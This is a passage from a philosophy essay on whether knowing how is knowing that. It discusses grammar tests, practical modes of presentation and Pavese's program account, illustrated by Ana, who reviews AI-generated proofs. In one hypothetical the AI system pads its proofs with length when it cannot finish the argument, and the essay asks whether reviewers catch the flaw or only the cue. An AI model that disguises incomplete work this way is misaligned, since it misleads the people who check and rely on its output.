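Bach and the linguist Barbara Abbott suggest that "how to swim" may be what linguists call a free relative, standing for a way of swimming. The phrase "what they gave me for dinner" expresses a question in "I asked what they gave me for dinner", but in "I ate what they gave me for dinner" it is a free relative and stands for some food. Bach points out that we can practise, perfect or demonstrate how to serve at tennis, and that we practise a way of serving, not a fact about it.

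Intellectualists reply with several tests:

- We can say "she has always known how to swim and has never wondered how". "Wonder" takes questions, so the shared "how" suggests that "know" takes one here too.
- We can ask "Mark knows how to do *what*?", which has two question words. Free relatives don't allow a second one.
- "Believe" accepts free relatives but not questions. If "how to swim" could be a free relative, we should be able to say "she believes how to swim", and we can't.

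In *Knowledge-How: Interrogatives and Free Relatives* (2018), Joshua Habgood-Coote concludes that the standard tests strongly favour reading the "how to" phrase as a question and leave no room for reading it as a free relative. Pavese adds an argument about learning. "Marco knows the capital of Italy" can mean either that he knows Rome or that he knows which city is the capital. "Marco learned the capital of Italy" can only mean that he learned which city it is. So "learn" doesn't seem to take a thing as its object the way "know" does, yet people come to know how to swim by learning how to swim.

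These tests make it likely that "how to" expresses a question after "know". Bach's tennis player is still awkward for the intellectualist, because what she practises is hard to describe as the answer to a question. But showing that "know" works like "practise" rather than "wonder" would take a further argument.

Bengson and Moffett's account of what it is to know a way to do something doesn't depend on the grammar. In *Nonpropositional Intellectualism* they describe a method for doing something as a sequence of types of act, where anyone who carries out the sequence does that thing. Knowing how to do something involves grasping a correct and complete conception of such a method, which requires a reasonable mastery of the concepts in it. They need this requirement because of cases like that of a tropical swimmer who has no idea what snow is. He is thoroughly familiar with swimming motions,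 and making those motions is a way to escape an avalanche, but he doesn't know how to escape one because he lacks the concept of snow.

David Carr had earlier made a similar objection, that knowing how has the wrong kind of object to be factual knowledge. Carr thought that knowing how relates a person to an act, whereas knowing that relates a person to a proposition. An intellectualist can answer that Ana is related to the act of spotting flaws because she knows a proposition about it.

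The choice between these views matters less for Ana's colleague than for philosophers, because on both views, what Ana knows or understands is about a way of spotting flaws.

### Languages that leave out the question word

Perhaps English speakers put a question such as "how to swim" after "know" only because of how English developed. In French, "Marie sait nager" means that Marie knows how to swim, but it is literally "Marie knows to swim". The Italian equivalent, "Maria sa nuotare", has no word for "how" either.

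Stanley replied that these sentences contain a question with an unpronounced question word. This is possible in French and Italian, whose verbs for "know" take questions in other sentences. It doesn't work for Russian, because Russian speakers can ascribe knowing how with the verb *umet'*, which never takes a question or a that-clause.

Ian Rumfitt and others therefore suspect that the English sentence is ambiguous between reporting knowledge of an answer and reporting something closer to an ability. Their main evidence is that other languages have two forms, and one can be true of a person when the other is false. In Italian, "Mario sa come nuotare", which includes the word for "how", may be true of a man who can't swim, but "Mario sa nuotare" would be false of him. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano, using the ordinary verb for "know" with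 a question, but that he doesn't know how to play, using *umet'*. Rumfitt also finds a trace of the distinction in English, since "she learned to swim" seems to imply that she can swim, while "she learned how to swim" may not.

Pavese explains the same evidence by distinguishing between knowing how people in general do something and knowing how one could do it oneself. Mario knows how a person swims but not how he himself could swim. The form with *come* ("how") can express either kind of knowledge, and it differs in meaning from the shorter form only when it expresses the general kind. She also points out that Italian speakers sometimes need *come* to describe the practical knowledge that people show in action. "Maria sa come prendere suo padre" means that Maria knows how to handle her father. Without *come*, it would mean that she knows how to grab hold of him.

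This is a good answer to the claim that English "knows how" is ambiguous. Pavese also uses translation to extend the linguistic argument to every language. If "Maria sa nuotare" is true whenever "Maria knows how to swim" is true, and the English sentence is true only when Maria knows an answer, then the Italian sentence is also true only when she knows an answer. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes the intellectualist's account of English. A Russian philosopher could argue in the opposite direction, starting from the view that *umet'* reports an ability and concluding that the English sentence does too. Translation shows that the sentences are true in the same cases, but it doesn't show which language reflects the structure of what Maria has.

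### What grammar can show about minds

Noë thinks this approach is "methodologically backward". Ryle made a claim about two kinds of knowledge, not about the sentences we use to report them, and philosophers have long known that grammar can mislead. Noë's example is his dog Pip, who knows how to catch a Frisbee. Stanley and Williamson observe that we also say things like "Pip knows that he will get a treat", so they see no special problem about dogs. Noë answers that what we say isn't the issue. Pip certainly knows how to catch a Frisbee, but whether dogs can grasp propositions at all is an open question in cognitive science, and a theory of grammar shouldn't be able to settle it.

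Noë also doubts that Stanley and Williamson have eliminated Ryle's distinction. On their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle grasps a proposition practically, and someone who has only read about cycling grasps it in another way. He says this is the old distinction in new terms. Ana still differs from the reviewer who has memorised a list of errors, whether or not both count as knowing facts.

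Devitt appeals instead to psychology, where researchers distinguish memory for facts from memory for skills. He takes this to be Ryle's distinction. Schwartz and Drayson argue that Devitt and the intellectualists are both asking whether practical knowledge is a relation to a proposition, and that they differ over what counts as evidence. They reject the suggestion, made by some philosophers, that Devitt is discussing minds while the intellectualists are discussing words. They also complain that intellectualists welcome scientific findings that support their view but reinterpret or dismiss those that don't.

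The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modest defence of the linguistic method. We say that people believe *that* it will rain, and treating beliefs as attitudes to propositions helps us predict what they will do. A good theory of belief should fit both the way we talk and the psychology, and so should a good theory of knowing how. This seems right, but it makes the linguistic argument one piece of evidence among several. Stanley allows that cognitive science might show knowing how to be like phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. In that case, his account of what we mean could be correct even though nobody has the knowledge we ascribe to them.

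### What people know when they act intentionally

The argument from action avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't start from sentences. Carr described a dancer who performs a piece called *Improvisation No. 15*. By coincidence, her movements are exactly those of someone signalling Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore, the flag code used by sailors. She knows how to perform the dance, but she doesn't seem to know how to recite the poem in semaphore. She couldn't do it intentionally, because she doesn't know that the movements spell out the poem.

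Intellectualists build on this connection between knowing how and intention:

1. If someone does X intentionally, she knows how to do X.
2. If someone does X intentionally, there are some means that she knows to be means for her to do X.
3. The best explanation of why these go together is that knowing how to do X consists, at least in part, in knowing that certain means are means for oneself to do X.

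Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the first claim. The third doesn't follow from the other two by logic alone, since intentional action might require two separate things. Anyone who drives legally has both a licence and a vehicle, but a licence isn't a kind of vehicle. The intellectualist argues that her view explains the connection between knowing how and knowledge of means, while her opponent has to accept it as a coincidence or explain it another way.

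Most of the dispute is about the second claim. Many philosophers of action hold that doing something intentionally requires a plan, and that a plan includes a belief about the means. Pavese uses an example to show that understanding a method isn't enough without such a belief. Miriam, who has been blind from birth and has never heard of chess, learns algebraic rules that happen to be a translation of the rules of chess. When she gains her sight and someone shows her a chessboard, she sees two ways of applying the rules to the pieces, one of which swaps the king and the queen. She understands both games perfectly, but until someone tells her which one is chess, she can't play chess intentionally and doesn't know how to play it, apparently because she doesn't know a fact.

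But a belief may be true by luck, and the intellectualist needs knowledge. John Gibbons offered two cases to show that true belief isn't enough for intentional action. A woman who wins a fair lottery doesn't win it intentionally, however much she wanted to. A man who has no idea which wire to cut and happens to choose the right one doesn't defuse a bomb intentionally either. Even if he has a correct hunch that it is the red wire, his success seems to be an accident. Gibbons explains both cases by saying that neither person knows the means to the end.

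Noë reads the lottery case differently. He says that winning happened to the woman, and that what she did was buy a ticket, which she knew how to do. He adds that one could even say she knows how to win, since all she has to do is enter fairly. His reading is plausible for the lottery but harder to extend to the bomb, because the man did defuse it. A critic of Gibbons could say instead that the man lacked control, since he would have failed if the bomb-maker had used the wires differently. Because the man lacks both knowledge and control, the example can't show which of them matters.

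The lottery case is also a problem for the intellectualist's own condition. The woman knows that buying a ticket is a way she *could* win, in the sense that winning that way is possible. If "could" meant only this, she would know how to win the lottery. Stanley uses a stronger sense, borrowed from Katherine Hawley, on which a person who knows how to do something would succeed if she tried in suitable conditions. But Bach observes that a basketball player can know how to take a three-point shot and still be likely to miss. So a way of doing something must be more reliable than buying a lottery ticket, but it can still fail often. Ana may therefore know how to spot flawed reasoning and still miss many flaws.

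Kieran Setiya objects that some intentional actions don't require even a belief about the means. For example, a man has recovered from an injury that paralysed his hand, but nobody has told him, and he doesn't believe that he can move it. He tries to clench his fist anyway, and it closes. He clenched it intentionally without believing that he could.

Pavese replies that the man must have given himself some chance of success, however small, and that a degree of confidence can amount to knowledge of a probability. She also replies that people build their plans out of simple actions like this one, and nobody could plan on clenching his fist unless he believed he could do it. The second reply doesn't quite fit this case, because the man isn't planning anything further and only wants to see what happens. The first may save the link between action and knowledge, but the man would then know only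 that this might be a way for him to clench his fist, not that it is one, as the original condition required.

Bach finds a further difficulty in simple actions. You can ring a doorbell by pressing it, and press it by pushing with your finger, so in each case there is a means you can know. But you don't push with your finger by doing something else, so it is hard to say what fact you know when you know how to push. Bach suggests that you only have to think of the action itself in a practical way.

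Most of Ana's reviewing, unlike clenching a fist, involves choosing means, such as rereading a definition or testing a lemma. She can know that these are means of finding errors, so the argument from action gives some support to the claim that her knowing how includes factual knowledge. The support is weaker when a proof begins to seem wrong to her, because she doesn't bring that about intentionally. If she noticed something without using any means she knew of, the argument doesn't show that she relied on knowledge of a fact.

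## Practical modes of presentation

A woman who cannot swim stands beside a pool with her instructor, who points at someone doing the crawl and says, "That is a way you could swim." The instructor is right, and the woman has good reason to believe her. So the woman now knows, of a particular way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. By the intellectualist's condition, she therefore knows how to swim, even though she would drown if she jumped into the deep end.

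Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, calls this the sufficiency problem. If knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, there must be some fact that nobody could know without knowing how to swim, and it is hard to find one. The woman could learn that people swim by kicking their legs like scissors while pulling their arms back through the water, and still sink. Her case is harder for intellectualists than that of Ryle's stupid chess player, who may not have heard everything the clever player knew, because she already knows the fact that intellectualists say matters for swimming.

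Stanley and Williamson raised this problem themselves. They answer that the woman knows the right fact but thinks of it in the wrong way.

### The man with burning trousers

Suppose John looks into a mirror, takes it for a window, and sees a man whose trousers are on fire. He believes that that man's trousers are on fire, but not that his own are. Many philosophers hold that the belief he has and the belief he lacks have the same content, because the man is John and so both ascribe burning trousers to the same person. The burning trousers come from Stanley and Williamson, and the mirror comes from Rusu's *Practical Modes of Presentation*, a later paper with the same main title as Glick's.

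Philosophers explain how John can have one belief without the other by saying that he can think of one man under two modes of presentation, as "that man" and as "me". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something. It can affect what people do. John, for example, won't roll on the ground until he thinks of the burning man as himself. The same is true of places. In Glick's example, Bob knows that Cambridge is cold but forgets that he is back from the Riviera. He sets out in a T-shirt because he isn't thinking of Cambridge as "here".

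Stanley and Williamson suggest that the woman at the pool is in a position like John's. She watches someone else do the crawl and thinks of it as "that way". A swimmer knows the same fact differently, because she thinks of that way of swimming under a practical mode of presentation. Thinking of a way practically is supposed to bring "certain complex dispositions", just as thinking of someone as oneself brings a readiness to act. Stanley and Williamson do not list these dispositions, and admit that explaining practical modes of presentation would be a substantial task.

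### Doubts about the practical way of thinking

Stephen Schiffer complained in 2002 that Stanley and Williamson had not given "the slightest clue" about what practical modes of presentation are like. Noë objected to their argument that such modes exist. They had argued that "Hannah knows that that is a way for her to ride a bicycle" can be true when "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" is false, and that a mode of presentation must explain this difference, as it does for the two reports about John. But everyone agrees that John and the man in the mirror are the same person, while only an intellectualist agrees that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact of the kind that Hannah already knows. Noë thinks we could just as well conclude that intellectualism is false.

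Glick replies that the argument from grammar gives an independent reason to think that both sentences report knowledge of a fact. Rusu sides with Noë. Even if the grammar shows that a cyclist knows a fact, it doesn't show that Hannah lacks a practical way of thinking about it, or what that would be. This seems right, because the grammar leaves open what else Hannah needs, which could be an ability.

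John Koethe argued that Stanley and Williamson's account already contains what it is meant to explain. They accept that people who know how to do something are able to do it unless some obstacle, such as an injury, prevents them. Now suppose that someone could think practically of a way of swimming without knowing how to carry it out. On their account she would know how to swim, yet she might be unable to swim with nothing in her way. To avoid this result, they must say that whoever thinks practically of a way knows how to carry it out. So their account of knowing how to swim becomes:

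> S knows how to swim if and only if, for some way *w*, S knows that *w* is a way for her to swim, and S knows how to carry out *w*.

"Knows how" appears on both sides of Koethe's version of the account. Stanley and Williamson could accept this, since they don't claim to define knowing how in other terms. Assassination, for example, is a kind of killing, even though it may be impossible to define without mentioning assassination. Glick replies that whoever regrets that it rained believes that it rained, but it doesn't follow that regret is a kind of belief. Koethe's version would likewise show only that knowing how always comes with knowledge of a fact.

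Intellectualists could instead deny that people who know how to do something can do it when nothing prevents them. That would block Koethe's argument but make it harder to explain what thinking practically contributes to success.

Glick's main criticism is that people who know how to do something and people who don't aren't naturally described as thinking differently. Joe knows how to wiggle his ears and Fred doesn't. Someone reliable tells each of them, "That is a way for you to wiggle your ears." Fred still can't do it, and nobody would suggest that he could if only he thought about that way of wiggling a little differently. John, by contrast, needs only to think "that's me". Saying that Fred lacks the right concept isn't a natural description of his trouble either.

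Rusu finds this one-sided, because cyclists and non-cyclists quite plausibly do have different thoughts about cycling. The problem, for Rusu, is that nobody has said which difference in their thoughts leads to success, when strength, coordination and nerves also matter. Glick's point is even weaker for a skill like Ana's. Because reviewing consists of thinking, it sounds natural to say that a poor reviewer isn't thinking about a step in the right way, though this may mean only that he thinks about it less well than she does.

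Glick rejects the idea that practical thinking is distinguished by how an action feels from the inside, for reasons that apply directly to Ana. People can know how to solve a puzzle or do a calculation without moving at all, so awareness of one's limbs can't be essential. Some people who have lost that awareness have even learned to move again without it. Remembering what the action feels like can't be essential either. If Joe hasn't wiggled his ears for many years, he may have forgotten the sensation but still know how to do it.

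That leaves the dispositions. Intellectualists usually say that a ski jumper with a broken leg still knows how to do a triple back flip. Glick imagines a former jumper in her eighties, in a wheelchair, who remembers everything she learned about jumping, and a man of the same age who has read widely about the sport but has never skied. If she still knows how to do the flip and he doesn't, there should be some difference in what they are disposed to do now, but it is hard to say what. If she no longer knows how, the obvious explanation is that she has lost the ability, but intellectualists say she can lose the ability without losing the knowledge.

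Glick suspects that practical modes of presentation are only a label for whatever the theory is missing. He makes up a parallel theory on which knowing George Bush is knowing that he exists, under an "acquaintance-based mode of presentation". Alice has only seen Bush on television, so she knows that he exists, but not under this mode, which requires meeting him. The parallel theory correctly implies that Alice doesn't know Bush, but only because Glick built the requirement of meeting him into the mode. Nobody would take this to show that knowing a person is knowing a fact.

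### What the swimmer could do today

Stanley later proposed an answer that doesn't use practical modes of presentation. When the instructor says "that is a way you could swim", "could" may mean that the woman could swim that way after training, or with the powers she has now. The instructor's statement is true only in the first sense. To know how to swim, the woman would have to know that she could swim that way now, and she doesn't know this because it isn't true.

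The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this answer on a case it credits to Glick. Mary is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory and forgets how she swims, although her physical state hasn't changed. Someone shows her a recording of her swimming the day before and tells her that this is how she can swim in her present physical state. She believes it, and it is true, so she knows the fact that Stanley requires. But she still doesn't know how to swim, and would drown if thrown into the pool.

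Stanley's defenders could question the description of the case, since it is strange to say that Mary can swim now if she would drown. Forgetting presumably changes something in the brain, which is part of her physical state, so perhaps what she hears about the recording is false. This reply saves Stanley's answer from the case, but Mary's "present powers" would then include whatever she lost when she forgot how to swim. The fact she needs to know would be roughly that she still has her skill, and she could know that only if she already had it.

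Glick, too, notices that Stanley's view comes close to saying that knowing how is knowing that one is able, because Stanley describes the hidden "could" in "knows how to swim" as expressing a disposition or ability. Intellectualists could accept this, since knowing how would still be knowledge of a fact. They could then drop practical modes of presentation, but they would have to give up the claim that an injured ski jumper knows how to do jumps she can't do.

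Stanley's answer also has trouble with sentences that don't contain "could". Hannah may watch a cyclist and know that *that* is how to ride a bicycle, without knowing how to ride a bicycle. Both descriptions contain the words "how to ride a bicycle", and Glick asks why these words should concern what Hannah could do after training in the first description but what she can do now in the second.

### Tasks as programs

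Pavese tries to explain practical modes of presentation instead of replacing them. In *Practical Senses* (2015) she begins with the logician Gottlob Frege's notion of a sense, which is a way of picking something out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses, although both pick out Venus. Pavese argues that the instructions in computer programs have senses of a practical kind. Her account can be set out in steps:

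1. At any given time, a system can perform some operations without breaking them into smaller ones. These are its elementary operations.
2. A program breaks a larger task into operations and specifies how to combine them.
3. Different systems may need different programs for the same task. A machine that can multiply computes 3 × 4 in one operation, but a machine that can only add has to compute 4 + 4 + 4.
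4. Both programs pick out the same task, much as two senses can pick out the same planet.
5. If a program breaks a task entirely into operations that a system can perform and combine, then the system can perform the task by following it.

Thinking of a task practically therefore means representing it through instructions that one can already carry out. When the woman at the pool thinks of the crawl as "that way", she picks out the right way of swimming, but she doesn't break it into steps she can do. This account gives much more than a clue about what practical modes of presentation might be.

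In *Practical Representation* (2020), Pavese illustrates the idea with four electronic keyboards that play the same four notes. One has only ordinary keys, so playing the notes takes four presses. The others also have special buttons that play two, three or all four notes with one press. People acquire something like these buttons through what psychologists call chunking, in which practice turns a sequence of movements into a single unit. According to Pavese, a keyboard with a special button can still play the notes one by one, but once a person's motor system has chunked a sequence, it can no longer run exactly that sequence as separate commands.

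The account also explains how people build complex skills from simpler ones. For example, playing a difficult song takes the ability to play its chords in the right order. Pavese (2016) argues in *Featured Philosop-her* that concepts combine in this way but mere dispositions don't, so a theory of skill should appeal to practical concepts.

This bears on Glick's objection about whether knowing how or practical thinking comes first. A pianist can think of what her fingers are doing as "these movements" while she plays, but seemingly only because she already knows how to play. Rusu suggests intellectualists could reply that someone learning archery already knows, in a practical way, various facts about holding things and moving her arms, and uses this knowledge to learn to shoot. The reply works only if archery is made up of such simpler actions, and an opponent could say that some skills don't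 divide into parts. Even if archery does, the same question arises for the simplest actions, since the pupil must at some point have learned to hold things.

### Ana's checklist

Suppose Ana gives a novice a checklist with the item "look for steps that do more than they should". The advice is sound, and he believes it and memorizes it. He then reads a proof with this step: the function *f* is continuous at every point strictly between 0 and 1, so *f* has an upper bound there. The step is invalid because the function 1/*x* is continuous at all those points but grows without limit as *x* approaches 0.

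Ana can break the advice on her checklist into things she can do. She asks what the step assumes and what is supposed to follow, and looks for a familiar example where the assumptions hold but the conclusion fails. After years of practice, she may not do these things separately. She may see "continuous", notice that the endpoints are missing, and think of 1/*x*.

The novice gets stuck because he doesn't know how much a step *should* do. Ana could give him smaller instructions. He can list the conditions and the conclusion, but he may not know any badly behaved functions to test them on. If Ana gives him ten such functions and tells him to try each one, he will reach 1/*x* and catch the error. On Pavese's account, he then represents this small task practically, as Ana does, but in smaller pieces.

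Here Pavese's account is better than the claim that Ana thinks "practically" and the novice doesn't, because it identifies what he lacks and suggests how a teacher could supply it. It also weakens Glick's complaint, because the novice improves when he thinks of the task differently, as a list of smaller tasks. But Fred won't learn to wiggle his ears from a list unless it includes something he can already do.

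But ten functions will not expose every error, and Ana can also think of a useful example when a proof is unlike any she has read. Telling the novice to "think of a useful example" would help him no more than the original checklist did. Pavese could say that finding examples is one of Ana's elementary operations. The explanation would then end with something that Ana can simply do, and Ryle's followers would say that it should have started with that ability.

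Pavese gives a similar answer to the problem of Ryle's pupil, who accepts every premise but can't see that the conclusion follows. She compares a rule of inference to a two-part instruction: add the premises to what you are taking for granted, then check whether the conclusion follows from the result. Because the rule is an instruction and not a statement, the pupil can't just write it down as another premise, and this stops the regress.

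She also explains why the rule can't be just a recipe for manipulating symbols. Someone in a closed room could reliably match premises with conclusions by their shapes without understanding that the conclusions follow from the premises. To understand the rule, a person must be able to carry out the check. This describes well what the pupil lacks and what Ana does for a living, but it describes an ability.

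### Thought or processing

When 1/*x* comes to Ana's mind, she may not be following instructions. Something in her may be processing the proof without her thinking about what it does. Pavese takes her model for practical representation from research on movement, where this kind of processing is normal. If someone decides to pick up a bottle, her motor system turns the decision into commands to her muscles, and she knows nothing about most of them.

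Neil Levy argues that skilled movement depends on representations that aren't made up of concepts, so an intellectualist who appeals only to practical ways of *thinking* can't explain it. Ellen Fridland makes a similar argument about motor control. According to Rusu, Fridland also holds that propositions must consist of concepts. If she is right, a motor command can't be part of a proposition, and intellectualists can't use it to show that skill is propositional knowledge.

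Pavese accepts that motor commands are non-conceptual. She compares them with perception, in which we can see a table top as rectangular from many angles without applying the concept of a rectangle. In *Practical Representation and Procedural Control*, a chapter of her book *The Practical Mind*, Pavese (2026) arranges practical representations in a hierarchy. She places motor schemas, which are more general programs for a kind of action, above motor commands, and allows for practical concepts above the schemas. A person could then know a fact through a practical concept, while non-conceptual commands handled the details of the movement. Pavese grants that it is debatable whether schemas are conceptual. Robertson and Hutto, in *Against intellectualism about skill*, reject her attempt to identify practical modes of presentation with motor representations, on empirical and theoretical grounds.

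A more sceptical opponent might deny that the motor system represents anything. When someone pulls the trigger of a rifle, a firing pin strikes a primer, the powder explodes and the bullet leaves the barrel. We can explain all this without supposing that any part of the rifle represents the shot, so perhaps we can explain bodily movement without representations too.

Pavese answers that something counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent, and that motor commands can. Her evidence comes from patients with ideomotor apraxia, a disorder of planned movement. They aren't paralysed, and they can explain how to do an everyday task, but if a doctor asks them to pretend to brush their teeth, they make the wrong movements. A patient who can't pick up a telephone on request may pick it up when it rings, so these patients haven't simply lost the ability to make the movements. Their errors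 aren't random, and Pavese thinks the motor commands are best described as prescribing a different task from the one the patient intends.

Something similar could happen to Ana. She might intend to compare what each step uses with what it delivers, while years of reading one system's output had trained her to react to long sentences. The task she intended would then differ from the task her trained reaction performed. But this mismatch may not be enough for misrepresentation. If an electrician miswires a switch, it turns on a different lamp from the one the householder intends, but we don't need to say that the switch misrepresents anything. Pavese also relies on the detail of what the patients do, and her evidence is about movement. Whether Ana's sense that a proof is wrong works like a motor command is an empirical question.

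Rusu points out that even if people have to think to learn simple actions, it doesn't follow that they still think when they raise a hand years later. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart held that experts eventually stop making decisions guided by knowledge and simply see what to do. If they are right about Ana, the instructions she once followed explain how she became a good reviewer but not how she spots errors today.

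### What the fact adds to the ability

According to Pavese, anyone who represents a task practically is able to perform it. Ryle's followers can ask what knowledge of the fact then helps to explain. The woman at the pool knew that the crawl was a way for her to swim, but she would have drowned if she had tried it, because she lacked the ability. Once she can swim, her ability explains why she stays afloat. If having or lacking the ability explains both outcomes, then what the intellectualist calls a way of knowing a fact seems to be an ability she has added to her theory.

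The entailment also causes problems within intellectualism. Stanley and Williamson wanted to allow that people can know how to do things they are unable to do. Rusu notes that for Pavese, knowing how to do something is enough for being able to do it intentionally, and therefore doubts that Pavese can explain how someone who merely knows how differs from someone who is also able. Habgood-Coote, in *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions*, describes the general difficulty that intellectualists start from propositions and then have trouble explaining why knowing how is practical.

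Pavese answers that an ability can be useless to someone who doesn't know what it is for. She calls such an ability "blind and adrift". Like Bengson and Moffett, she uses the example of a swimmer who can't intentionally escape an avalanche, but in her version the swimmer lacks knowledge of a fact, namely that swimming movements are a way to escape.

Reviewing offers a similar case. Suppose a man has spent years solving puzzles in which he must find something that meets every condition on a list except the last. He is quicker at this than Ana, but he has never learned that a step in a proof fails when something meets its conditions and not its conclusion. He has the abilities a reviewer needs, yet he doesn't know how to spot a flawed proof, though he could learn how from a single sentence.

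This is a good answer to the charge that the fact adds nothing. It shows that abilities aren't always enough and that knowing a fact can complete them. But the novice with the checklist has the opposite problem. He already knows that looking for steps that do too much is a way to find flaws, but he lacks the ability to do it. To count Ana's whole competence as factual knowledge, the intellectualist must treat her abilities as part of how she knows the fact. This is consistent, but it means that Ana and the novice can know the same fact about how to find flaws, so her colleague's reason for trusting her more has to be what she can do with it.

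Some intellectualists put the practical element in the *knowing* rather than in a special way of thinking about what is known. Waights Hickman's *Knowing in the "Executive Way"* (2019) sets out conditions for knowing something in this practical way, an idea it draws from Ryle's positive remarks about knowing how. Applied to reviewing, the view might be that Ana and a weaker colleague both know that a bound for each point need not be a bound for all of them, but she uses this criterion as she reads, while he can state it when asked.

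This avoids Glick's complaint, because it doesn't require the weaker reviewer to be thinking of the criterion under the wrong mode of presentation. It also brings intellectualism very close to Ryle's contrast between the museum and the workshop. Ryle's followers could accept most of this description and still insist that using a criterion well is an ability. They and the intellectualists would then disagree only about whether to call that ability a way of knowing a fact.

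Pavese has also moderated her claim about skill. In *Intellectualisms*, another chapter of *The Practical Mind*, Pavese (2026) says the book will explain the distinctive features of skill in terms of knowledge without fully identifying skill with states of knowledge. Someone who holds this view can credit Ana with knowing a great deal about how to find errors, but can't infer merely from Ana's skill that every exercise of it is a case of knowing some fact.

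## Reliable detection and knowing how to detect

The argument for heeding Ana begins with the claim that she knows how to spot flawed reasoning. Her colleague would support this claim with her record. Suppose that over several years she has flagged nine in ten of the flawed proofs she reviewed and only one in ten of the sound ones. She can evidently tell the two apart, at least for the kinds of proof she has reviewed. But philosophers have described people who know how to do things they can't do, and people who can do things without knowing how, so a good record may not be enough to show that she knows how to spot flawed reasoning.

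### Knowing how without being able

Stanley and Williamson imagine a master pianist who loses both arms in a car accident. She can no longer play, but they think she still knows how to. If they are right, knowing how doesn't require ability, which is a problem for Ryle's view that knowing how is an ability.

The pianist is a harder case for a follower of Ryle than the ski instructor, who may know only how one does the jump. She did know how to play, and the accident doesn't seem to have taken any knowledge from her. A follower of Ryle can answer that it didn't take the relevant ability either. A pianist in a room without a piano can't play, but nobody thinks she regains an ability when someone brings one in. Perhaps her arms are like the piano, something she needs to exercise an ability she still has. She can still hear that a student is rushing because of bad fingering and tell him what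 to change.

The choice is easier for reviewing. If Ana lost her sight, she couldn't read proofs, but she would still know how to spot errors, and she might find them as well as ever once she got used to hearing proofs read aloud. If a stroke left her unable to follow an argument from one line to the next, it would be strange to say that she still knew how to spot bad arguments and had merely lost the ability, because following arguments is most of reviewing. So Ana's kind of knowing how seems to require an ability, whatever one says about the pianist.

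Tiredness, or a famous author's name on the first page, might stop Ana from finding an error she would normally catch, so one poor result is weak evidence that she doesn't know how to find such errors. This matters for experiments on overseers, which often test people once, under one set of conditions.

### Being able without knowing how

Snowdon describes a man in an unfamiliar room who hasn't looked around. The room has an obvious exit that he could easily open, so he is able to get out, but he doesn't yet know how.

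Hawley's example of Susie is closer to Ana's case because Susie succeeds repeatedly. Susie thinks her smoke annoys Joe, but he is actually annoyed by her tapping on her cigarette packet. If she started keeping her cigarettes in her pocket, she would stop annoying him without knowing why. Hawley compares success in action with truth in belief. Repeated success needs something more to be knowing how, just as a true belief does to be knowledge.

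Ryle made a related point in *The Concept of Mind*. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either of them intelligent, because they meet a standard without applying it to what they are doing. We credit the clockmaker and the trainer instead.

Suppose Ana shares an office with Ben, whose record is exactly as good as hers. The AI system they review tends to pad a proof when it can't complete the argument, so most of its flawed proofs run to more than twelve pages and most of its sound ones don't. Long proofs make Ben uneasy, but he hasn't noticed this. When he flags a proof, he sincerely says that something in the argument felt forced. Then the developer retrains the system, and length is no longer related to soundness, with one in five proofs long among both the flawed and the sound.

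| | Flagged, of 100 flawed proofs | Flagged, of 100 sound proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, before the change | 90 | 10 |
| Ben, before the change | 90 | 10 |
| Ben, after the change | 20 | 20 |

Ben now does no better than someone who flags one proof in five at random. If Ana responds to the mathematics, her figures should stay roughly the same.

Ana and Ben's colleague could have told them apart before the change if he had looked at short and long proofs separately instead of only at the averages. Ben flagged every long proof and no short one, so he missed all ten short flawed proofs and flagged all ten long sound ones. If Ana's mistakes have nothing to do with length, she would have caught about nine of the ten short flawed proofs and flagged about one of the ten long sound ones.

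This check only works for a feature that somebody has thought of. After ruling out length, the colleague would still have to worry about the number of lemmas, the tone and the typesetting. He would also have to decide which of Ana's track records to consult. She might be right nine times in ten about proofs in general, nearly always about algebra, and only half the time about proofs from a system released last month, and one proof can belong to all three groups. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument that it also arises for intellectualism. Intellectualists say that Ana knows a way of spotting flaws, and that way can also be described more broadly or more narrowly.

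Ben could have ended up like this without being careless. Each time an author admitted to an error in a long proof, Ben became a little warier of long proofs, much as a seal's habit grows stronger when it is given a fish after each trick. Such feedback reinforces a response to whatever has accompanied errors in the past. Ana learned from the same feedback, so her years of experience don't guarantee that she learned to respond to the right thing.

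### What Ryle's followers add to ability

Ryle's followers can't say that any ability is knowing how, since that would include Ben's. Ryle thought that a skilful person is ready to detect and correct lapses, to improve on successes and to learn from other people's example. Suppose an author convinces both reviewers that a proof they flagged is sound. Ana rereads it, finds that she had distrusted a change of variables, sees why it was legitimate, and doesn't make that mistake again. Ben also wants to improve, but he is mistaken about what made him uneasy. He decides to be less suspicious of integrals and goes on flagging long proofs. Their colleague can observe this difference over several months, even if Ana never explains a verdict.

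Setiya takes knowing how to do something to be the ability to carry out an intention to do it. This seems to imply that Susie knows how to annoy Joe after all, since she intends to annoy him and always does. A defender of the view can avoid this result by requiring that the intention guide the performance, so that a person succeeds by doing what they mean to do. Susie doesn't mean to tap on the packet, and Ben doesn't mean to flag proofs for being long, so neither meets this requirement.

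Ana could still meet this condition, even though she doesn't intend to feel uneasy. Her intention could guide her reading by making her slow down at an estimate or go back to a definition, and the suspicion could then come by itself. A lot of intentional looking is like this. Someone meeting a friend at a station walks along the platform and looks at faces on purpose. He doesn't recognize her on purpose, but he still knows how to find her in a crowd.

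Löwenstein holds that a competent person's understanding of an activity, including what counts as doing it well, guides what they do. This best explains what is wrong with Ben. He understands reviewing and would readily agree that a long proof can be sound, but his understanding doesn't guide his flagging. If Ana's understanding guides her, her unease should fade when the author supplies a missing justification and persist when the author merely shortens the proof. An intellectualist may point out that understanding what counts as a flaw looks like knowing some facts. Löwenstein can accept this without reducing knowing how to knowing facts.

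Habgood-Coote tries to combine the two camps' views. The argument from grammar suggests that knowing how is a relation to propositions that answer a question, but it leaves open what the relation is. Knowing how is also closely connected to action, which suggests that it is some kind of ability, though not what the ability is directed at. Habgood-Coote proposes that knowing how to do something is the ability to answer, "on the fly", the question of how to do it. Elsa can know how to calm people down without knowing one fact about calming that fits everyone, because she can work out how to calm each person while she is dealing with them.

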